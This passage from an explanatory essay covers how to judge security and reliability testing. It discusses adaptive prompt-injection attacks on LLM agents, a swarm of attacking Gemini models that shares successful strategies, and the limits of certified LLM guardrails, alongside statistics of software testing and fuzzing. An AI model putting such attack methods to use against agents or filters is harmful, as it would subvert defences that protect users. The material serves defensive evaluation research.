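If *A* and *A*′ are two sets of attacks and *A*′ includes everything in *A*, then the worst-case losses satisfy

$$W(A) \le W(A').$$

An attacker with more knowledge, more attempts or looser limits can still use every attack that was available before. If a search for attacks does worse when given more freedom, it has therefore missed at least one that works.

Most of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list follow from this. The first four are that one-step attacks succeed more often than attacks that take many steps, that attackers who can't see inside the network do better than attackers who can, that random guessing finds adversarial examples the gradient search missed, and that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate. The fifth is that an attack with no limit on the changes succeeds less than 100% of the time, even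 though the attacker could replace the whole image with a different one.

The same reasoning applies to tests on language models. *SpanGuard* (2026) reports adaptive tests of its own defence, SpanGuard, and of a rival, AttriGuard, using two search methods. Against SpanGuard, a greedy search succeeded 0% of the time and an evolutionary search 12.9%, so the greedy search missed attacks that work. Against AttriGuard, the greedy search did better, succeeding 19.4% of the time compared with 9.7% for the evolutionary search. The higher figure for each defence is more informative, and a third method might find more successful attacks.

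Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which uses rules outside the model to decide which actions an agent may take. Across three groups of tasks, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack, written by hand to look like a routine step, succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker could have sent the standard attack instead, so their true success rate is at least 4.2%. The researchers suggest that the disguise made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instruction, and they acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and they tested only one small model.

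The email and calendar tasks, one of their three groups, show why a test should include a version that ought to fail, in this case the agent without Progent. No attack on that agent succeeded in these tasks, so the 0% attack success rate with Progent is not evidence that the defence works. The agent could carry out only three of the six injected goals even when asked directly. Asking directly is the closest thing to an unrestricted attack on an agent, so hidden instructions were unlikely to achieve the other three.

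A tester can also plant known flaws and count how many the search finds. The fraction found is a first estimate of the search's detection power, the probability that it would find a flaw if one existed.

Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts is also useful. If the curve is still rising when testing ends, the final figure understates what a more persistent attacker would achieve. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may have stalled while there were still attacks to find. The search that Nasr and colleagues used mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet it failed in nine of the 29 scenarios that human competitors beat.

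A search can pass all these checks and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't catch every case of obfuscated gradients.

Attack results also need checking for false successes. One attacking model that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which wasn't a real break. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

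### How test results age

A mechanism's worst-case loss stays the same as long as the mechanism and the threat model do, but the best known attack can only get stronger. A test result therefore describes how a defence performed against the attacks available when it was tested.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly results have changed for prompt injection. By mid-2025, fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models, but adaptive attacks got through that autumn. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public competition between human attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

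Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker from 16 copies of a language model, which work in teams, share notes and see each other's best attempts. Together they get 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the target carries out an unrelated action that the attacker specified. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

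| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |

In these runs, a tester with only the Flash models would have found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon attacked the same target, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Resistance was still falling when the budget ran out, so a longer search would probably have found more successful attacks.

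Attackers also learn from each other's successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 34% of scenarios when the attackers worked from a fixed collection of strategies, but in only 5% when they started with an empty collection and could add each strategy that worked.

These figures aren't failure rates for Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other protections that normally surround the Gemini models. The injected actions were also mostly harmless, so a model that carried them out might still refuse a harmful one. In a separate test with the usual protections on, a version of the attacker using a different model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts, while an older public attack broke it in 2.

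Old results are also hard to update for new models. Most researchers who build adaptive attackers withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse, so nobody else can rerun the attack. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker that they could reproduce, the one that succeeded 2 times out of 80.

General hacking skill may predict which models make dangerous attackers. Kurakin and colleagues compared five models' attack performance with their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software. Argon scored 87%, the other four scored between 22% and 54%, and Argon was the strongest attacker against both targets in the comparison. The evidence for a wider link is weak because there were only five models and the differences among the other four were small.

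## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

If testers draw their trials at random from the conditions in which people will use a system, a run of successes puts an upper limit on the failure rate, the probability that the system fails on one such use. An attack search doesn't give a probability of failure, because its result depends on how good the attackers are. Random testing works well for modest failure-rate targets, but it can't show that a system meets the targets aircraft designers work to, and it gives little protection against an adversary.

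### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of every other use. The probability that *N* trials in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is tiny if *p* is large and *N* is long. At 95% confidence, testers rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left standing solves

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

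The approximation replaces ln(1 − *p*) with −*p*, which is accurate when *p* is small.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 4.97% of the time, and a worse system would do so less often. The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular system is better than 1 in 1,000, which also depends on how good such systems usually are. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

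Going from 95% to 99% confidence changes the 3 to 4.6, so it takes only about 50% more trials, but dividing the limit on the failure rate by ten takes ten times as many. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the figures for systems that act only on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Showing with 99% confidence that such a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in England.

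### What failure-free hours predict

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate how much longer a continuously running system will keep going. Bayesian statistics start from a prior belief and update it on the evidence.

Let *λ* be the unknown number of failures per hour. A system with rate *λ* survives *t*<sub>0</sub> hours of testing with probability *e*<sup>−*λt*<sub>0</sub></sup>. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give every value of *λ* equal weight. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the updated belief about *λ* has density *t*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*λt*<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over that belief gives

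$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ more hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 99% chance of surviving another 10, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. Under the same belief, there is a 95% probability that *λ* is below 3/*t*<sub>0</sub>, so here the Bayesian method and the earlier one give the same bound.

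A system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, so demonstrating a median life of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that their starting belief is rather unrealistic, because it treats a rate between 1,001 and 1,002 failures an hour as just as likely as one between 1 and 2, which nobody would expect of serious software. They therefore also considered an observer with real prior beliefs who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that the median life is a million hours. In their example, the observer must start out believing that the system has a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The 1,000 hours of testing raise this to 50%.

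The test adds so little because the observer already gave the system about a 92% chance of passing. A more doubtful observer would learn more. Someone who gave the system a 50% chance of passing and a 25% chance of lasting a million hours would, after a pass, also be 50% confident that it would last a million hours. But that observer must already believe that the system is probably either quite poor or extremely good, and 1,000 hours of testing can't justify that belief. One way to express such a belief is as a probability of perfection, the probability that the system has no flaw of the relevant kind.

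Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's record gives little support for strong prior beliefs. If a development method has met its target in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones and that someone has established that those met the target.

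### Targets of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of suffering such a failure, and the total risk is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which means an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average. Running ten copies until one fails would take 114,155 years, and running 10,000 copies would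 take 114 years. Even then, the estimate would be very imprecise because it would rest on a single failure.

The number of decisions a system makes matters more than the number of hours it runs. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second makes 360,000 decisions in 10 hours, so to meet the mission target, each decision can have a failure probability of only about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same target takes 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually do more work per input, which reduces the gain. Testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

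Computing has become much cheaper since then. A million computers running for 1,000 hours each would log a billion hours in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation makes very long tests feasible, but they argue that other doubts then limit confidence in the results. The simulator may not behave like the real environment, and the program that checks the answers may itself be wrong. If there's a 1% chance that the checker can't recognise some kind of failure, a billion hours with no detected failures can't justify more than 99% confidence that such failures are rare. Readers had often credited their earlier paper with a hard limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

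Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. The aviation software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 recommended good practices instead of setting a numerical target for software errors, because no available method could give enough confidence in such a number. British nuclear guidelines of the time barred plant designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add separate safety mechanisms.

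### Debugging has diminishing returns

Testers usually fix the faults they find. A reliability growth model uses the whole history of failures and fixes, instead of only the failure-free run at the end, by fitting a curve to the times between failures and extending it. Littlewood and Strigini give the results for a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total testing time (seconds) | Estimated average time to next failure (seconds) |
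|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood found the same pattern in every data set his research centre analysed. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them helps less. In a large collection of problem reports from IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running.

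Butler and Finelli extended such curves for six programs from an earlier experiment, which had measured how often each program failed as its bugs were removed one by one. The first program's curve reached the flight-control target after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across all six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curves remain accurate so far beyond the data.

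Redundancy can lower the failure rate by less than a simple calculation suggests, because some inputs are harder than others and separate teams make similar mistakes. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system goes with the majority, so it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, this happens only about 3 times in 10<sup>12</sup> runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

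Testing can't easily establish that failures are independent either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

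### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/*N* bound applies to real use only to the extent that the tests resemble it. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Sizewell B's software went through intensive testing before the plant received its licence, but the tests weren't representative of real demands. Experts therefore had to judge the software's reliability from all the evidence, and they settled on 1 failure in 1,000 demands instead of the 1 in 10,000 originally required.

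Trials must also be independent. If 3,000 tests consist of 300 situations with ten trivial variations each, and the variations of a situation always succeed or fail together, then *N* is effectively 300 and the bound is 1 in 100. Tests are usually only partly correlated, which makes the effect on the bound harder to calculate.

Testing can count a failure only if the person or program judging the results recognises it. If the judge notices a random half of all failures, a clean run of *N* trials limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/*N*, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6/*N*. If the judge never notices a certain kind of failure, the run puts no limit on how often that kind occurs. In the auction example, a checker that compares the price with the software's own record of the second-highest bid would miss every case in which that record is wrong.

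Finally, the system has to stay the same. A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and earlier tests could not have detected it. Littlewood conservatively advises treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free trials since then. A team that tests, fixes and retests until it gets 3,000 failure-free trials can claim the bound only if all 3,000 came after the last fix. Even then, repeated attempts give a bad version more chances to pass by luck, so the team's real confidence is somewhat below 95%.

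### An adversary chooses the input

A system can meet all these conditions and still be defenceless against an attacker. Suppose a program accepts 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and fails on exactly one. A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of including that input, so the program will almost certainly pass them all. The resulting bound of 3 failures in a billion uses is correct, and far above the true rate for random inputs, but an attacker who knows the bad input can make the program fail every time.

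Write *f*(*x*) = 1 if the program fails on input *x* and *f*(*x*) = 0 otherwise, and let *D*(*x*) be the probability that ordinary use produces *x*. The failure rate is an average over inputs, while the attacker's result is a maximum:

$$p = \sum_x D(x) f(x) = 2^{-64}, \qquad W = \max_x f(x) = 1.$$

The average here assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Random testing estimates *p*, but *W* is 1 unless *p* is exactly zero.

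As with Dijkstra's multiplier, there are too many inputs to test them all. But an attacker rarely has to guess, because the program's code may reveal the bad input, as it would reveal a secret password that a programmer left in. If one of the rare IBM faults had security consequences, ordinary users might wait 5,000 years to encounter it, but an attacker who knew its trigger could use it at once.

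The bound applies to an attacker who only draws random inputs the way the tester did, but it gives little assurance against many attempts. If the true failure rate is at the limit of 3/*N*, an attacker who makes *N* attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Security testers often use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes or other errors. A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing leaves a residual risk, the probability that the next generated input would reveal a bug. Marcel Böhme proposed a way to estimate this risk in *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like the search for new species. Each path through the tested program is a species, and each generated input is a sighting.

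The estimate comes from the codebreaker Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If *N* inputs have exercised *n*<sub>1</sub> paths exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next input takes a new path}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

This is because any of the *N* inputs could have come last. The last input would have taken a new path only if no other input took the same path, which is true of *n*<sub>1</sub> of them. If 50 paths were each seen just once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 20,000.

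In *Towards the absence of bugs*, Barakat quotes Böhme's rule that if a campaign has exposed no error, this estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The reasoning works if a new bug appears only on a new path. A bug that depends on particular values can break that assumption, because an input with harmless values may already have taken the same path.

The 3/*N* bound also applies when a fuzzer draws every input from one fixed distribution. If a million inputs produce no error, the bound on the chance of an error per input is 3 in a million, which is tighter than 1 in 20,000. The Good–Turing estimate has the advantage of measuring how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach, even after it has found bugs. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), testers can also predict how much the risk would fall with more inputs, and certification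 bodies could set thresholds for that risk.

Most popular fuzzers change the distribution of their inputs as they run. A greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and changes them further, so its search improves. If a bug needs four particular bytes in a row, a random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of containing them in the right place. But if the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte lets the input reach new code, so the fuzzer can keep that input. Once three bytes are correct, a random change to the fourth has a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the bug.

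Past results are then a poor guide, because most of them come from a time when the fuzzer couldn't reach the bug. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimates designed for a fixed distribution substantially understate the risk of a greybox campaign. An engineer who relies on these estimates may need to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the estimated level. The paper proposes estimates that correct for the bias.

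The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) notes that earlier work estimated the expected number of new pieces of code the next input will reach, which is at least as large as the chance of reaching any. If one input in 1,000 calls a function with 20 unexplored pieces, it adds 20 in 1,000 to the expected number but only 1 in 1,000 to the chance. Testers who use the larger number may continue long after testing has stopped being useful.

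Even a perfect estimate would describe only the next input from this fuzzer. *Assurances in Software Testing* explicitly limits the estimate to an attacker with no more resources than the assessor and a fuzzer no more efficient than the assessor's. The estimate doesn't cover someone with a better fuzzer or the patience to read the code. Adaptive fuzzing is still closer to an attack than random testing is, since it can make a one-in-billions event likely.

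### A certified guardrail for a language model

AI developers have begun to attach similar bounds to guardrails, the filters that allow or block messages to and from a language model. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model with written instructions as the filter. The method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit of 10%, 20% or 30%, with 90% confidence.

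Their simpler method generates 20 candidate sets of instructions, tests each on attacks that weren't used to write them, and picks the most permissive candidate that meets the limit. Since every candidate may miss some attacks, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the calculation behind 3/*N* to any number of failures.

Jawad and colleagues require 99.5% confidence for each candidate to correct for choosing among 20. If each candidate were slightly worse than the limit and had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 88% of the time. With the 149 attacks in one of their certification sets, even catching every attack would show only that a candidate's miss rate is below about 3.5%. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 5,300 attacks without a miss.

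A second method repeatedly rewrites the instructions based on the certification results. Repeated rewriting could tailor the instructions to the particular attacks in the test, so the method releases only limited information about each result and adjusts the confidence level as it goes. To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues randomly split one data set 50 times and ran the method on each split with a miss-rate limit of 20%. It certified a set of instructions in 49 of the 50 runs, and in all 49 the miss rate on new attacks stayed below 20%.

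Those new attacks came from the same collection as the certification attacks. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, in the users or in the model that acts as the filter can invalidate the certificate, and that the certificate doesn't cover adaptive adversaries. For example, suppose the filter misses 1% of one kind of attack and 80% of another, and the first kind makes up 90% of attacks. The overall miss rate is 8.9%, within a 10% limit. Once attackers notice the difference and use only the second kind, the miss rate rises to 80%.

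Jawad and colleagues also tested the instructions against an attacker who could send up to 100 variants of the same attack and needed only one to get through. Uncertified instructions from two ordinary optimisation methods eventually missed about 80% of the attacks. Instructions certified at the 10% limit missed no more than 7%. The certified instructions also blocked 42% of harmless messages in the main test on the same data set.

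This test used only 30 attacks, so 7% means two misses. With two misses in 30, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true miss rate is almost 20% at 95% confidence. The attack variants came from a bank prepared in advance and used against every filter, so the attacker didn't adapt to any particular filter.

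## When does a failed search suggest that no flaw exists?

One flaw may be enough for an attacker, so a defender needs to know whether the system has any. A failed search is some evidence that it has none. The strength of that evidence depends on the search's detection power, which is how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed.

### Bayes's rule for a failed search

Let *p* be the probability, judged before the search, that the system has a flaw, and let *d* be the detection power. If there is a flaw, the search misses it with probability 1 − *d*. If there is none, the search always comes back empty, provided that the testers check every apparent success and discard the false ones. Bayes's rule then gives

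$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose a flaw is as likely as not, so *p* = 0.5. If the search had an 80% chance of finding an existing flaw (*d* = 0.8), its failure lowers the probability of a flaw to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If it had only a 10% chance (*d* = 0.1), the probability falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. Odds of 1 to 1 fall to 0.2 to 1 after a failed search with *d* = 0.8. If a second search with the same power also fails, and its chance of missing the flaw doesn't depend on whether the first search missed it, the odds fall to 0.04 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.04. But if the second search repeats the first, it will miss whatever the first missed, and the probability stays at 0.17.

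Searches can overlap in this way without being identical. Suppose that two teams always find 80% of the flaws in systems of this type, and neither ever finds the other 20%. Each team has a detection power of 0.8, yet the second team's failure adds no evidence to the first's. A second failure is informative only to the extent that the second team was likely to find a flaw the first one missed. Years of human play against KataGo had not revealed the ring attack, so another thousand games of the same sort would have been weak evidence that no such attack existed.

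The starting probability matters as well. If *p* is 0.9, a failed search with *d* = 0.8 still leaves a 64% chance of a flaw.

### Confidence is not the probability of being right

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, apply this reasoning to software tests. They define a program's testability *t* as the probability that one test exposes a fault if the program has one. It depends on how the testers choose inputs and on how well they can recognise that something went wrong. After *T* independent tests, the detection power is

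$$d = 1 - (1-t)^T.$$

With a testability of 1 in 1,000, a series of 3,000 tests has a detection power of 0.95. Bertolino and Strigini show that it can be very misleading to report this number as 95% confidence that a program which passes is free of faults, as other researchers had proposed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and the tests catch 95% of the faulty ones. The 200 perfect programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program picked at random from those that passed has a 29% chance of being perfect.

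They also ask the reader to imagine two programs, one written by programmers known to be incompetent and the other by the best company in the field. If both passed the same few tests, they would have the same confidence level, but nobody sensible would trust them equally.

High testability isn't always good for users either. A developer could raise it by making the program more fragile, so that any fault is more likely to cause a failure. Tests would then catch more faulty programs, but the faulty programs that passed would fail more often in use. Suppose a program with a 10% prior chance of being perfect passes 1,000 tests that mirror real use, and the testers notice every failure. With a testability of 1 in 10,000, its expected failure rate after the tests is about 9 in 100,000 uses. Raising the testability to 1 in 1,000 increases that rate to about 77 in 100,000, while a much larger increase,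 to 1 in 100, reduces it to about 0.4 in 100,000.

Bertolino and Strigini recommend making faults easier to notice during testing without making the program fail more in use. Developers can add checks on the program's internal state, or run three separately written versions and use the majority output. Testers can then detect a fault when one version disagrees with the other two, and users don't receive the faulty output because it is outvoted.

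### Estimating detection power

Testers have to estimate a search's detection power, usually by planting flaws and counting how many the search finds. Measuring it directly would require a complete list of the system's flaws, and testers who had that list wouldn't need the search. Every method of estimating detection power can give a wrong result.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the entrants were fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. For the final, the organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code, and the teams together found 54 of the vulnerabilities, or 77%. This is their combined detection power, so no single system's could be higher on the same set. The systems also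 found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, but their detection rate for such vulnerabilities is unknown because nobody knows how many they missed.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because people can only plant flaws they think of. For the auction program from the first section, the estimate could be far off. If someone planted a fault that always charged the winner the second-highest rival bid, the random search would find a profitable lie about once in 30 rounds. It would almost certainly find this fault in 10,000 rounds, but it would very probably miss the real fault at $640 and $639.

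Planted faults can also make a search look weaker than it is. Andrews (2005) compared real faults with artificial ones in several programs and found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Faults made by automatic changes to the code matched the real ones more closely.

Those automatic changes are the basis of mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small alteration, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a missing statement. The copies are called mutants, and the share of them that a set of tests catches is its mutation score. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked 230,000 mutants against 357 real faults from five Java programs. It counted a fault as coupled to mutants if tests good enough to catch the mutants would also catch the fault. This held for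 73% of the faults. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutation, and 17% were not coupled to mutants at all. A set of tests could therefore have a perfect mutation score and still miss many real faults.

Even the 73% may be too high for undiscovered faults. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 code changes that looked like bug fixes and kept only those whose fault they could reproduce with an existing test and isolate from other changes. Developers had already found every fault in the study, and undiscovered faults may resemble mutants less.

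Researchers also disagree about how well a mutation score predicts whether tests will catch real faults. Just and colleagues found that sets of tests with higher scores caught more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a study of a large collection of programs by Papadakis and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation after allowing for the number of tests. Larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults, which can make the two seem more closely linked than they are. The score also depends on which mutants are counted. In one case in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, the same tests score 26% if mutants in code that no test ran are included, and 41% if they are left out.

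Reviewers can estimate detection power from real flaws by comparing the results of two teams that searched independently. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, which suggests a detection power of 0.8. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, which suggests 0.6. If the first team's 20 are 80% of all the flaws, there are about 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 different flaws, so about two remain undiscovered.

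This calculation assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find. If the system also had 25 flaws that neither team could find, the lists would look the same, and the estimate of two remaining flaws would be far too low. If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high, because their lists will barely overlap even if both searched well.

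Overlap also can't be used to estimate detection power when both teams find nothing, which is when the defender most wants the estimate. Testers then have to borrow one from another system. For example, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios where humans beat the defence. Someone who ran that search on a new defence could use 0.69 as a first guess at its detection power, but only if the new defence resembled the old ones.

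Estimates also go out of date as developers fix what the testers find. Debugging tends to lower testability, so a search that found most of the earlier flaws may be poor at finding those that remain. Bertolino and Strigini propose switching to a different kind of test after each round of fixes.

Bertolino and Strigini trust planted faults for small procedures, where one simple alteration may well resemble a real mistake. In large, mature systems, many failures come from subtler problems, such as two modules making different assumptions about the data they exchange. Two faults can also hide each other's effects, which planting one fault at a time won't reproduce. They conclude that there is no trustworthy way to measure the testability of very reliable software, but they still recommend the mathematics because it exposes hidden assumptions and mistakes in intuitive judgements.

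### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) asks how well a test has probed a claim rather than how probable the claim is. Under her severity requirement, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would probably have given a result that fit the claim less well if the claim were false. When the claim is that a system has no flaw, a search that finds nothing meets the first condition. It meets the second only if it would probably have found a flaw had one existed, so a search that would miss nine flaws in ten provides almost no support, however long it ran.

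One result can support some claims well and others poorly. In Mayo's example, a plant discharges cooling water that should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 100 readings average 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 150 has a severity of about 0.98, because a true average of 150 or less would nearly always have produced readings that averaged less than 152. The claim that the true average is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16.

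The same calculation applies to 3,000 random trials without a failure. The claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses has a severity of 0.95, which matches the earlier 3/*N* bound. The claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses has a severity of 0.26, because a system with exactly that failure rate would fail at least once in 3,000 trials only 26% of the time. The claim that it has no flaw at all has a severity of practically zero, since a sufficiently rare flaw would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

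A Bayesian can still usefully estimate the probability that no flaw exists. The estimate depends on what Bertolino and Strigini call testability, which is the chance that a test triggers a fault, averaged over the faults a program might have and weighted by how likely each one is. If most of the likely faults are easy to trigger, a clean run is good evidence that the program has none. The weights come from beliefs about what kinds of mistakes programmers make. Severity doesn't use these beliefs, so it avoids the risk of getting them wrong, but it often provides only weak support for the claim the defender cares about most, that no flaw exists.

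The best-known dispute is over prior probabilities. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, retells an objection by the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson. In Howson's example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the claim that they are ill seems to have passed a severe test, yet it has only about a 2% chance of being true.

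Mayo replies that her method isn't meant for this case. The person is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, so anyone can calculate the probability. Dethier agrees, and attributes the same position to the founders of classical statistics. On that view, Mayo could also accept the 29% in the example of the 10,000 programs, where the share of perfect programs is known and one program is chosen at random.

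They disagree when the case is not a random draw. Mayo's example is Isaac, a student from a town where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes an aptitude test with the same 5% error rates. A Bayesian who uses the town's rate as the prior still gives him only about a 2% chance of being ready. Mayo objects that the rate for a town is not the probability for a particular person in it. Dethier adds that, by this reasoning, Isaac had hardly any reason to take the test, and that such a prior can carry prejudice into the result.

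Bertolino and Strigini's example of two companies supports the other side. It seems reasonable to hold a firm's record against its next program, but unfair to hold a town's record against Isaac. Dethier concludes that such examples don't settle the dispute. But he argues that error probabilities measure something people have reason to want, which is whether a belief would have been different if the facts had been. Someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be 99.99% sure that it has lost, but would be just as sure if it had won. Similarly, an auditor who approves an excellent company's program without looking at it will usually be right, but would have approved a flawed one just as readily.

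Mayo's other main complaint is that selecting results can leave the Bayes factor unchanged. This factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and it can be the same whether researchers planned a comparison in advance or picked it because it looked good. Suppose a company hires ten independent teams, each with a detection power of 0.9, and publishes a report from one that found nothing. If the system has a flaw, there is a 65% chance that at least one team misses it, so the severity is 0.35 instead of 0.9. A Bayesian who treats the report as if it were the only search lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.09. One who knows how the company chose it would use the 65% chance of getting such a report and lower the probability only to 0.39. Both severity and Bayesian calculations can give a sensible answer, but only if readers know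 about the other nine searches.

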